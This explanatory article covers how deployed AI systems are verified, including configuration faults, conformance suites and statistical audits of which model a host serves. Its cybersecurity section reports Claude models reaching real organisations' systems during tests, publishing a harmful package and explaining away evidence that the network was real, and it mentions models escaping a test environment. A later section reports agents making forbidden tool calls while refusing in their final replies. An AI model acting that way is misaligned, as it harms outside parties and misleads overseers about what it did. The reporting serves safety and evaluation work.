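# Verifying deployed AI systems: how architecture and configuration are analysed

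## What does it mean to verify a deployed AI system?

A deployed AI system is a trained model together with its software, settings, tools, permissions and surroundings. Examples include the chatbot on a bank's website and a program that answers a shop's email and pays out refunds. Verifying such a system means checking whether it meets its specification, a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. Engineers have long done this for railway signalling, autopilots and operating systems, and much of the vocabulary comes from that work. The trained model is a new kind of component because nobody wrote it line by line or can tell from inspecting it what it will do next.

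### The model and the system around it

The EU's AI Act gives different duties to providers of models and providers of systems, so the boundary between the two matters in law as well as in engineering. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found that existing definitions leave this boundary ambiguous. They define a model as trained parameters (the numbers, or weights, that training adjusts) and the architecture that computes with them. A system consists of one or more models, an interface to an environment, and the configuration that connects these with any other components. A prompt, a randomness setting and a database of documents for the model to consult are therefore outside the model, while a small add-on set of weights that adapts a finished model to a task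 is part of it. Filters are harder to place because some are hand-written rules and others are classifiers with their own trained weights.

Configuration covers every choice an operator can change without retraining the model. *Compass* (2026), a paper on tuning systems that combine several models with ordinary programs, defines a configuration as one complete choice of values for the adjustable parameters. If the parameters have sets of possible values P₁, P₂, …, Pₙ, the configuration space is the product C = P₁ × P₂ × … × Pₙ. Strictly speaking, changing a single value produces a different system, and evidence about the old system may not carry over.

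Many deployed systems are agents. An agent is a model in a scaffold, the program that gives the model prompts, memory and tools and lets it act in several steps. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) represents an agent as A = ⟨M, H⟩, where M is the model or models and H is the harness (another word for the scaffold), and divides H into six parts. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) lists eight parts, and there is no standard list yet. For verification, the number of parts matters less than whether the description includes every control that a requirement depends on.

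### One request, layer by layer

In an invented example, an online shop has an AI customer-service agent that reads emails, looks up orders and issues refunds. The agent may refund up to 200 euros on its own, but a member of staff must approve anything above that. A customer writes that a lamp arrived broken and asks for 150 euros back.

The email first reaches the serving stack, the software and hardware that turn a request into model input, run the model and parse its output. A language model takes in a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A **chat template** therefore joins the shop's instructions, the email and any earlier messages into one string, with markers that show where each party's text begins and ends. The template has to match the one used in the model's training. If the markers are wrong, the model may fail to distinguish the shop's text from the customer's.

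The **system prompt** contains the shop's standing instructions, which cover the refund policy, the tone of the replies and the 200-euro refund limit. Gertler and colleagues stress that such text is context for the model and not an enforced rule, so anything mandatory needs a control outside the model's discretion. A sentence in the prompt against refunds above 200 euros makes them less likely but not impossible. Many systems also fetch documents and add them to the prompt. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) points out that every response then also depends on the document collection and the retrieval policy.

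Next the serving stack runs the **model weights** on this input and computes a probability for each possible next token. The result depends on **numerical precision**, because computers store numbers with a limited number of digits. For example, bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, rounds 1.00012 to 1.0. Because of rounding, (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c), and the order of the additions depends on how the hardware divides the work. The differences are tiny, but they can change which token ranks first when two are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows two runs on the same question whose answers differed from one word onward. At that word, "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run, while "have" led "know" by 46.65% to 46.64% in the other.

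**Sampling settings** control how the serving stack picks a token from these probabilities. At temperature zero it always takes the most probable token, which engineers call greedy decoding. Above zero it draws at random, and raising the temperature makes it more likely to pick less probable tokens.

The finished text may contain a request to call a tool, with an order number and an amount. An **output parser**, which is ordinary code, finds that request and turns it into a function call. Small parsing mistakes can be expensive. For example, a parser that ignores the decimal comma in "150,00" reads the amount as fifteen thousand instead of one hundred and fifty.

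**Tools** are the functions that the agent can call, and **permissions** determine which calls run automatically, which need a person's approval and which are blocked. A **sandbox** is the technical boundary around the files, networks and processes that the agent can reach. Gertler and colleagues distinguish permissions from sandboxes because they fail independently. A process inside an intact sandbox can still carry out a destructive action if no permission rule stops it, and an approval policy cannot contain a process that has escaped its sandbox.

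**Filters** check incoming or outgoing text, for instance to block a reply that contains a card number. **Memory** carries notes from one conversation to the next, so a false note about a customer today can affect a refund next month. The **outside environment** includes the order database, the payment service, the customer, and the colleague who approves large refunds. The shop controls only some of it. If the payment service pays but its confirmation gets lost, a scaffold that retries without checking whether the payment went through will pay twice.

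An agent usually goes through this loop several times for one email. After each tool call, the scaffold adds the result to the model's input, and the model produces the next step. The loop ends when the model writes a final reply or the scaffold reaches a limit.

### The refund agent's settings and requirements

The refund agent has the following components, on the pattern of a worked example of a research agent by Gertler and colleagues.

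| Component | In the refund agent | Settings |
|---|---|---|
| Model and serving stack | One language model | Model version, numerical precision, temperature 0 |
| Prompts | Chat template; system prompt with the refund policy | Template version, prompt text |
| Tools | Read email, look up order, request approval, issue refund, send reply | Tool list, tool descriptions |
| Permissions | Limit check in front of the refund tool; approval queue for staff | Limit of 200 euros, names of approvers |
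| Sandbox | Network boundary around the scaffold | Access to mail server, order database and payment service only |
| Filters | Check of outgoing replies for personal data | Rules, thresholds |
| Memory | Notes on each customer | Retention of 90 days, access rights |
| Run control | Loop, retries, log | At most 15 steps per email, one retry, logging on |

It must meet three requirements:

1. **Approval.** The agent never makes a payment that leaves the total refunded on an order above 200 euros, unless a member of staff has approved that payment beforehand.
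2. **Confidentiality.** The agent sends details of an order only to the customer who placed it.
3. **Correct decisions.** In at least 99 of 100 refund requests, the agent's decision agrees with the shop's written refund policy.

Approval and confidentiality are safety properties, meaning that something bad must never happen. The record of a single run (a trace) is enough to show a violation. The requirement on correct decisions is a rate, so one wrong refusal does not breach it, and checking whether the agent meets it requires a large sample of decisions.

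### Verification, validation and evaluation

More than 100 contributors from 13 countries agreed on the research priorities in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), which states the verification question as "Does the system meet its specification (behave as desired)?" The words in parentheses are slightly too broad, because a system can meet its specification exactly and still behave in ways nobody wanted. Engineers therefore also use validation, which checks that the specification and the finished system meet the needs of users, developers or society.

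AI researchers took this distinction from systems engineering. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) is an influential statement of it and formed the basis of an open letter with more than 8,000 signatures. The article defines verification by the question "Did I build the system right?" and validity by the question "Did I build the right system?" It uses verification in a strict sense, to mean proof that a system has certain formal properties. Casper and Mindermann count any qualitative or quantitative justification as verification, including tests and simulated attacks. This wider sense suits deployed systems better, since proof can show that a system meets the approval requirement but can hardly show that it meets the requirement for correct decisions.

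Russell and colleagues also gave the general form of a verification theorem: if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. For the refund agent, ψ might be the approval requirement, and φ would include the assumption that the payment service pays exactly the amount in the request. Even if the theorem is sound, the shop can still lose money because φ is false or ψ is the wrong requirement. Suppose the shop had required only that no single refund exceed 200 euros without approval. An agent that paid three refunds of 150 euros on one 450-euro order would comply. In the article's own example, a robot vacuum cleaner tasked with cleaning up as much dirt as possible keeps emptying its container and cleaning up the same dirt. No proof can catch such a mistake, because a proof takes the specification as given.

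Evaluation, a looser term, means measuring what a system does on chosen tasks, typically with a score as the result. A score becomes evidence for verification only once someone has stated what score the specification requires and on which inputs. The score depends on the configuration as well as the model. Gertler and colleagues cite a comparison on 50 programming tasks in which the model Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% (one task) in one scaffold and 12% (six tasks) in another. These counts are too small to give the ratio much weight, but each score still describes the model and scaffold together. Casper and Mindermann accordingly want evaluation reports to document the system version, the environment, the success criteria and the assumptions that link the observed behaviour to a risk. They add that a model often complies with harmful requests more readily as an agent than as a chatbot. Safety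 results for the chatbot are therefore weak evidence about the agent.

### Why ordinary software verification does not carry over

With conventional software, an engineer can read the code, trace each part to a requirement and sometimes prove that the two agree. That understanding is indispensable for the most dangerous systems. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) puts the usual target for critical computer-based control systems at less than one failure in a billion demands, far beyond what testing alone can support. A tester would need about three million independent trials without a failure to support even a rate of one in a million with 95% confidence.

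A model has no such design to read. Its behaviour comes from training on examples, and Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that it is currently infeasible to understand a model well enough for strong assurance. It also lacks a complete specification. According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), the data specify what a learned component should do, and data can never cover every combination of inputs. Nobody knows how to define formally when an image contains a car, and defining when a customer's complaint is justified is no easier. Mathematical methods can certify that a network withstands certain narrow kinds of change to its input, but they do not scale to large networks, so verification of the learned part has to rely on testing.

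Testing is also difficult because the same input can produce different outputs. Random sampling is one cause, but setting the temperature to zero does not fully remove the variation. Yuan and colleagues ran four small open models at temperature zero under 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size (how many requests the hardware handles together). In the worst case, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model running in bfloat16, accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. The variation disappeared with 32-bit arithmetic. On a larger mathematics benchmark, the same model varied by only about one point. An operator who rents a model over the internet usually controls neither the processors nor the batch size, so a passed test is weaker evidence than it would be for a conventional program.

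The National Academies describe many applications as open worlds, where a system will meet inputs that its designers never saw, even within its intended area of use. They mainly have vehicles, robots and medical imaging in mind. Email is at least as open, because a customer can write anything, in any language, including text designed to get the agent to pay.

### What the architecture makes possible

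Most layers of the refund agent are ordinary software. Before the refund tool runs, the limit check adds the requested amount to the total already refunded on the order and, if the sum is higher than 200, looks for an approval. A programmer can read that code in a minute. The check stops every unapproved payment above the limit, whatever the model writes, as long as four conditions hold. Every payment must pass through the check, the check must use the amount that the payment service will actually pay, two simultaneous payments must not be able to exceed the limit together, and only staff must be able to create approvals. An analyst can investigate each condition without understanding the model.

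Bloomfield and Rushby base their whole approach on this idea. They surround the AI component with simpler guards, some conventionally engineered, and argue that this can give strong assurance for the whole system with only weak assumptions about the AI. Russell and colleagues had hoped for something similar from a "componentized architecture", in which properties of the whole system follow from guarantees about its parts and how they are connected.

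The approach has limits, even for the refund agent. A guard that checks whether decisions are correct would have to judge whether the lamp really arrived broken, which is the kind of judgement the shop handed to the model. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the same difficulty with self-driving cars, whose guards need machine learning to detect other vehicles. They also warn that complex systems often fail through unexpected interactions among components that each work correctly, as in the double payment after a lost confirmation.

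Formal analysis of this kind is also not yet routine. Casper and Mindermann list proofs about scaffolds and containment measures as a research direction. They call current methods neither common nor practical for frontier systems, and see no way at present to get strong assurances about how such systems behave. Their assessment is a strong reason to doubt any claim about a model's general behaviour, but it applies much less to a few lines of code that check a limit.

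### The kinds of evidence

A proof shows mathematically that every run allowed by a formal description of the system satisfies a requirement. A test runs the system on chosen inputs and records whether those runs met the requirement. A runtime check inspects the system's actions while it operates and may block an action before it takes effect. Attestation is signed evidence from trusted hardware about which software it is running, which lets an outsider check whether the deployed system is the one that was analysed. An assurance case is an argument that connects all this evidence to the claim that the system is acceptable for a stated use.

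## How much can implementation and configuration change behaviour?

Even when its weights are unchanged, a model can lose more than four fifths of its tool calls or carry out requests that it refuses in conversation. The evidence comes from companies' accounts of their own faults and from experiments in which researchers hold the model fixed and vary what surrounds it. Outsiders can check little of what a company writes about its own servers, but these accounts are still worth reading closely because they often list the tests that the faulty system had passed.

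### Kimi K2 on vLLM

The Chinese company Moonshot AI has published the weights of its model Kimi K2, so anyone can run it on their own machines, for example with the open-source serving engine vLLM. In vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an engineer describes using vLLM to run Kimi K2 on Moonshot's tool-calling benchmark of 4,000 requests. On Moonshot's own service, the model had made 1,286 tool calls, all of which matched the declared format of their tools. The engineer expected a similar number from vLLM version 0.11.0 but got 218.

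Counting failed requests would not have revealed the problem. The post reports an overall success rate of 99.925% for the repaired system, with 3,997 of 4,000 requests completed, and the counts for the broken run also add up to 3,997. The fault was found because the benchmark counted tool calls, which could be compared with a figure from Moonshot's service.

Most of the failures came from one missing argument. Kimi's chat template takes an argument called `add_generation_prompt`, which makes the prompt end with the markers that open the assistant's turn. Without them, the prompt ends after the user's message, and the model continues the conversation as plain text instead of starting a reply. Kimi's code accepted this argument through a catch-all for extra parameters, while vLLM, as a security measure, passes on only arguments that a function declares by name. Each choice is defensible on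 its own, but together they caused vLLM to drop the argument without an error message. The engineer found the mismatch by building the prompt outside vLLM and sending the finished text to a lower-level interface, which eliminated most of the failures. Moonshot's team then declared the argument explicitly.

Another fault affected conversations that already contained tool calls. A message that consists only of a tool call can have an empty text field. vLLM converted the empty string into its standard internal form, a list with one empty text item. Kimi's template was written to handle a string, so it printed the list into the prompt, including the brackets and quotation marks, and the model received a garbled history. Moonshot changed the template to accept both forms.

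vLLM also threw away usable calls because of their labels. Kimi's format gives each call an identifier such as `functions.search:2`. When the history contained identifiers from another system, the model sometimes imitated them and wrote `search:2`. The parser looked for the tool's name after the full stop, found no full stop and discarded the whole call. Moonshot's own service avoids this by rewriting old identifiers before they reach the model, a step that does not come with the published weights.

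For the repaired system, the post's table lists 1,007 valid calls and 318 invalid ones, while its text gives 971 and 316 without explaining the difference. On either count, about three-quarters of the calls were valid, which is far better than the first run but well short of Moonshot's perfect score.

Some of the remaining errors were calls to tools that the request had not offered, such as an image generator mentioned earlier in the conversation. Moonshot's service prevents these calls with a component called the Enforcer, which restricts the model's output during generation so that it can name only tools on the current list. vLLM had no such component at the time. This matters for permissions because an operator who takes a tool off the list may assume that the model can no longer generate calls to it. On vLLM it still could, and the scaffold would have had to reject them.

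The post reports no harm to users, though anyone running the same versions would have had the same problem. Hosts have since improved. By 15 November 2025, at least six outside hosts of the model produced between 96.7% and 100% valid calls, according to *K2 Vendor Verifier*, Moonshot AI's comparison of these services.

A host's software can also ignore settings that the user requests. In August 2025 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis ran OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on competition mathematics problems through eleven hosts. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, reports a median score of 93.3% for six of them and 80% for Microsoft's Azure. Azure was running an old version of vLLM that ignored the request for high reasoning effort and used the default, medium, for everyone. After an update, Azure also scored 93.3%. The lowest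 score, 36.7%, came from a host that sells heavily compressed models, so it doesn't show how much scores can vary when the weights are unchanged.

### Anthropic's servers in 2025

The Kimi faults showed up on every run of the benchmark. Intermittent faults are harder to catch, as Anthropic found in August and early September 2025. The company's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a routing error that sent some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for very long inputs. At first this affected 0.8% of requests. On 29 August a routine change to how the company spread traffic across its servers raised the share, which peaked at 16% in one hour on 31 August. The router tended to send a user's follow-up messages to the same server, so some people kept getting worse answers while others noticed nothing. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent,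 had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

A separate misconfiguration sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so a few Thai characters might appear in the middle of an English answer.

A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding the third bug. Anthropic's engineers added it after noticing that their code sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature zero. In August 2025 they fixed what they believed was the cause, a mismatch between 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic, and removed the workaround. This exposed the third bug, a separate fault in a fast approximate method for finding the most probable tokens. The method returned wrong results only for certain batch sizes and model configurations, and its behaviour could change when an engineer turned on debugging tools.

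Anthropic's benchmarks, spot checks and small trial releases did not stop any of this. The company blames noisy evaluations and the model's tendency to recover from isolated mistakes. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. Symptoms differed between hardware platforms, so the complaints did not point to a single cause. One remedy is to run quality tests continuously on the production servers. That makes sense for the routing error in particular, because a test on a separate copy of the system cannot reveal that the live router is sending requests to the wrong place.

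### Claude Code in spring 2026

In March and April 2026, users again complained about Claude Code. This time the serving stack was sound, and people who called the same models directly through Anthropic's API did not have these problems. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in Claude Code, which also affected two related products.

| Change | In force (2026) | Models |
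|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Old reasoning deleted after an idle hour, with a bug | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Length limits added to the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Reasoning effort controls how long the model works on a problem before it answers. Anthropic lowered the default because high effort occasionally took so long that the program seemed frozen. Its tests had shown that lower effort gave slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks, and it wrongly expected users to prefer the shorter waits. It added notices explaining how to change the setting, but most people kept the default.

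Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation, so that at each step the input shows why the model made its earlier edits. To save resources, the program was supposed to clear old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, it kept clearing reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session. If the user sent a message while the model was in the middle of using a tool, even the reasoning for the current step disappeared. The agent kept working with less and less record of its reasons, and users reported forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool. Anthropic believes the bug also used up usage allowances faster, because the servers could no longer reuse text they had already processed.

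This change had passed several human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. The bug appeared only in sessions that had gone stale, which a short test would never produce. It was also hard to reproduce because of two unrelated changes, an internal experiment with message queues and a change in how the program displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause. When they later gave Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 the faulty code to review, along with the other code repositories it depended on, only Opus 4.7 found the bug. The bug involved the interaction between the program's handling of the conversation, the programming interface and the model's reasoning feature, so a reviewer who saw only one of these had little chance of spotting it.

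Two sentences in the system prompt set length limits of 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic tested the prompt for several weeks, and its evaluations showed no decline. After the complaints, engineers ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company removed the limits immediately. It calls their effect "outsized" but doesn't name the evaluation or give a margin of error, and a 3% drop on one test among many is weak evidence by itself.

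The timing made the changes hard to tell apart. From 26 March to 7 April the lower effort and the deletion bug were both active, but the bug affected only people who had returned to an old session. For six days in mid-April none of the three changes was in force. Then the length limits took effect alongside a new model, which users could easily have blamed instead. Together the complaints suggested a broad but inconsistent decline, and at first Anthropic could not distinguish them from normal variation in feedback. On 23 April it reset all subscribers' usage limits. It has not said how many people the changes affected. It now plans to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to have more of its staff use the exact public version.

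### Security tests with an open internet connection

The next case caused damage to outsiders. Anthropic measures its models' hacking skills with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. For one group of these exercises, the model was told in its prompt that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. But the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that had built the test environments.

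Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reports on a review of 141,006 test runs. Claude models gained access to the real systems of three organisations in six of the runs, which Anthropic groups into three incidents. In the most serious incident, the model reached a database containing several hundred rows of a company's production data. In another, a model published a harmful software package, which ran on 15 real systems before the public repository removed it.

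The earliest of these incidents dated from April, and no check had caught them. Anthropic concedes that someone should have validated every route to the internet before the runs began and watched the logs in real time. It started looking for incidents on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test environment, and found all three by the next day. Anthropic reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

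In July Anthropic considered the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of the models' alignment. The models had been told that they were offline, so they had some reason to treat everything they found as part of the exercise. Six weeks later the company withdrew this view. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) judges the models' conduct misaligned because they explained away evidence that they were on the real internet and pursued the task recklessly. It also adds a fourth incident, from January 2026, found in transcripts that the first search had missed. A further scan of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else of similar severity.

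The evidence is most detailed for Claude Mythos 5, the model that published the package. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model the tool results from that run, one at a time and without context, and the copies judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the run itself, the model clearly concluded this in its written reasoning for about 1% of its actions. Researchers also replayed the run from a point where the model was about to commit to publishing, and added stronger hints that the network was real. The model then wrote that the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it still went ahead in roughly 45% of them, about as often as before. It stopped taking that route only when a line stated outright that the machine was a live host on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays.

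These experiments weaken the July explanation, but they also show how much the wording and position of an instruction matter. The original prompts had not stated which systems were in scope. When researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope, the model stopped in 90% of replays if the reminder came last in its input, but in only 40% if three steps of the model's own work followed it. The models also ran without Anthropic's usual filters against hacking, as is normal in such tests. The company found that the filters of its model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents reported in July.

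All of this is still a company's assessment of its own models. Anthropic has engaged METR, an independent evaluation organisation, to investigate for an initial eight weeks, with an option to extend. As of early December 2026, no findings appear to be public. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a METR review released in October, is separate work and is based only on an internal risk report.

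Anthropic believes that the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been sealed as intended. However, an accurate understanding of the network does not guarantee good conduct. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in its own tests, again without the filters. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the intended scope of the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations.

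In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the environment's configuration. It now asks testers to verify that configuration before every evaluation and to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet". If the network turns out to be open, a statement that the model has no access would be false, but the instruction would still apply.

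### The same model as a chatbot and as an agent

An operator can also change a chatbot's behaviour just by giving it tools, even when every part works as intended. Casper and Mindermann warned that models often comply more readily with harmful requests when they act as agents, and a good deal of measurement now supports this.

In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) gave eight open-weight models the same harmful requests in several settings. In plain conversation, six models refused more than 90% of the requests. When models had tools and were told to use them, refusal rates fell by 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B had the largest drop, from 94.1% to 9.6%.

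In the intermediate settings, a system prompt written for an agent made little difference without tools. Adding tool descriptions lowered refusals by 6.4 to 38.9 points, even though the prompt asked for an ordinary conversational answer. Tool descriptions therefore affect how often a system refuses, as well as what it can do. Part of the gap could come from scoring, because a judge model scored the plain conversations, while a program scored the settings with tools by looking for the relevant calls.

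Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, used a measure that does not depend on how often a model refuses in general. If R is the set of harmful requests that a model refused as a chatbot, the measure is the share of R that led to an unsafe call once tools were available:

Δ = |{r ∈ R : the run with tools makes an unsafe call}| / |R|

For five open models, Δ ranged from 9.8% to 51.9%. The wording differed between the two settings because the requests with tools named specific tools. The lowest figure, for Command R 7B, is less reassuring than it looks because the model called a tool for only 11% of the harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe.

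Larger commercial models have shown the same gap. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026, *Mind the GAP*) tested six of them in February 2026 and found runs in which the model made a forbidden call and then refused in its final reply, so anyone who read only the replies would have counted those runs as refusals. With a system prompt that stressed safety, this happened 219 times, in about 5% of the runs with harmful requests.

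The system prompt had a large effect in these tests. GPT-5.2 avoided forbidden calls in 73% of runs with the safety wording, 31% with a neutral prompt and 16% with one that encouraged tool use. The corresponding figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5 were 95%, 80% and 74%. Much of the difference between models came from how often they used tools at all. Among neutral-prompt runs with at least one tool call, none of the six models avoided forbidden calls more than 24% of the time.

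Running a model in a scaffold can make it more likely to comply with harmful requests, but does not always do so. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) compares models with and without scaffolds built for scientific research. An automated method that keeps rewording a harmful request succeeded on 2% of requests against GPT-5.5 alone, and on 38% to 60% when the model ran in a scaffold. When harmful requests were not reworded, however, all four models complied as often in one of the scaffolds as they did alone, or slightly less often.

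Agents that operate a computer through its screen may cause harm because they fail to combine pieces of information. In *SEAM* (2026), an agent could detect the hazard only by combining information from several pages. Adding one sentence describing the hazard to the user's instruction reduced harmful actions by 16.3 to 80.7 points across ten general-model configurations, although the pages stayed the same. Proprietary models did far less harm even without the added sentence. Three of the five achieved this partly by not acting, and completed only 24.2% to 65.5% of the harmless versions of the tasks.

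### Wrong values, wrong interactions and wrong beliefs

An analyst would have to look in different places for the faults in these cases. Some faults, such as the medium effort setting and the length limits, are values that worked as intended but were the wrong choice. An analyst can find such a fault in the configuration and measure its effect by running the system with both values, provided that the evaluation covers the right tasks and is large enough to detect a difference of a few per cent.

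Most of the others are faulty interactions between components. Kimi's template and vLLM each handled arguments in a reasonable way, but together they produced a prompt without an ending. Anthropic's old workaround hid a compiler fault until someone removed the workaround for a good reason. Inspecting one component at a time will usually miss these problems, and so will a test that never produces the necessary conditions, such as a stale session or a particular batch size. The difference between chatbot and agent behaviour is a related problem, although nothing in the system is broken. The model passed its safety test in one configuration and was deployed in another.

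The security tests show another kind of fault, in which the model's input described its surroundings wrongly. Someone had to compare the prompt with the actual network to find the error, because proofreading would not have revealed it. The online shop's refund agent could have the same fault if its system prompt described the payment service as a test copy but the agent was connected to the real one. The limit check would still hold back unapproved refunds above 200 euros, but the agent would pay out smaller refunds in real money.

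## How can anyone tell which model and settings are running?

Test results and proofs describe one configuration, so they can't be relied on if the operator is running another. Suppose the online shop rents the model for its refund agent over the internet. It sends the model's name with each request and gets text back, but nothing in the reply shows whether the host ran that model, a cheaper one or a heavily compressed copy. An honest host can also run the wrong settings by mistake, as Azure did when it ignored the requested reasoning effort. Anyone with an ordinary account can check for such differences with a conformance suite or a statistical audit. Cryptographic proofs and hardware attestation can give stronger evidence, but they need the host's cooperation.

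### Conformance suites

A conformance suite is a fixed set of tests with published reference results. Moonshot's first suite for Kimi K2 focused on tool calls. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* introduces the Kimi Vendor Verifier, a broader suite with six checks.

| Check | What it runs | Fault it should expose |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-verification | Requests with various settings | Host does not enforce the limits on temperature and other parameters |
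| OCRBench | Reading text in images, about five minutes | Broken image pipeline |
| MMMU Pro | Questions about varied images | Wrong preparation of images for the model |
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics with very long answers | Bugs in the cache of intermediate results, damage from compression |
| K2VV ToolCall | Requests that may need a tool | Calls at the wrong moment or in the wrong format |
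| SWE-bench | Programming tasks in a scaffold | Faults that show up only over a full agent run |

A host must pass the pre-verification before the other checks begin. Moonshot put it first because many of the odd benchmark scores users reported came from wrong sampling settings. Its own service now requires temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.95 when the model reasons before answering. Top-p 0.95 limits sampling to the most probable tokens that together make up 95% of the probability. The mathematics check allows answers of up to 98,304 tokens because cache bugs and compression damage may not show up in short ones. Moonshot's own service scores 98.4% on this check, averaged over 32 attempts per problem.

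The whole suite takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. A host can run it before a launch, but few customers would repeat it every week, and a configuration can change the day after a test. A pass shows that the service performed like Moonshot's own on these tasks at that time, but not that the same model was running, because another good model might score as well. A dishonest host could also recognise the public test questions and send them to a better server.

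### Statistical audits from outside

An auditor who wants to know which model wrote a reply can treat the matter as a hypothesis test. Let P be the distribution of the claimed model's replies and R the distribution of a cheaper substitute's. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, describe a host that sends a fraction ε of requests to the substitute by the mixture

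Q = (1 − ε)P + εR.

The null hypothesis is that ε = 0. The test's false-alarm rate is the chance that it flags an honest host, and its power is the chance that it detects a dishonest one. Small values of ε are the hardest to detect because most of the replies are genuine.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin made the problem widely known by comparing replies from 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models (an endpoint is one host's service for one model) with replies from the reference weights. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) reports that 11 of the 31 differed. The result comes from an older generation of models and hosts, and it did not establish fraud, because undocumented compression or sampling settings also change the distribution of replies.

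Bruckner's own method needs only one word per reply. It works because language models are bad at choosing at random. Asked for a random number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 all thirty times, while Claude Sonnet 5 most often answered 47 and Llama 3.3 most often answered 53. Bruckner asked 165 models ten such questions in four languages, collecting about 326,000 replies for 34 dollars. The test measures how far an endpoint's answers are from those of a trusted reference and accepts the endpoint if the distance is below a threshold.

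With all 40 combinations of question and language, the equal error rate was 7.3%, meaning the test wrongly rejects 7.3% of genuine endpoints and wrongly accepts 7.3% of impostors. With eight combinations, or about 120 requests, the rate was 10.6%. These rates are low enough for screening but too high to justify an accusation. If 5 endpoints in 100 served the wrong model, a test with the 7.3% rate would flag about 12, and 7 of those would be genuine.

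Bruckner also compared 34 pairs of hosts that served the same model. In 10 pairs, the two hosts' answers differed more than the answers from the most similar 5% of different-model pairs. GPT-4 answered noticeably differently on Azure than on OpenAI's own service. Updated weights or openly declared compression could explain such differences. The method does not work for models that always reason before they answer, which excludes some of the most capable ones.

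IRIS, the audit by Zhang and colleagues, asks for short random strings, such as eight digits. A classifier trained on labelled replies scores how untypical each reply is of the claimed model, and a reply above a threshold counts as a tell. Let q be the share of the substitute's replies that are tells. Each request to a dishonest host then produces a tell with probability at least εq, so the chance of seeing none in m independent requests is at most (1 − εq)^m, which is no more than e^(−εqm). If the auditor accepts a probability δ of missing the substitution, the number of requests needed is

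m = ln(1/δ) / (εq).

Suppose that 42% of the substitute's replies are tells, the host diverts 10% of requests, and the auditor accepts a 5% chance of missing the substitution. Then m = ln(20) / (0.1 × 0.42) ≈ 71.3, so 72 requests are enough.

In practice, an audit needs more requests than the formula suggests. The formula assumes that a single tell is enough to flag the host, which works only if honest replies are almost never tells. To keep false alarms below 5% over 72 requests, at most one honest reply in 1,440 may be a tell, and demonstrating this with 95% confidence takes about 4,300 honest replies with no tells. For their large trial with 17 models, Zhang and colleagues therefore used a more cautious test, which compares the rate of tells with the claimed model's normal rate. They simulated diversion by mixing in replies from the substitute model. With 80 requests, the test caught a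 10% diversion in only 30% of audits and a 30% diversion in 85%, with false alarms averaging 1.7%. These figures exclude 54 of the 272 pairs of models, which the method could not separate well enough to begin with. Many of those pairs were close relatives, and a cheaper relative is a natural choice for a host that wants to save money unnoticed.

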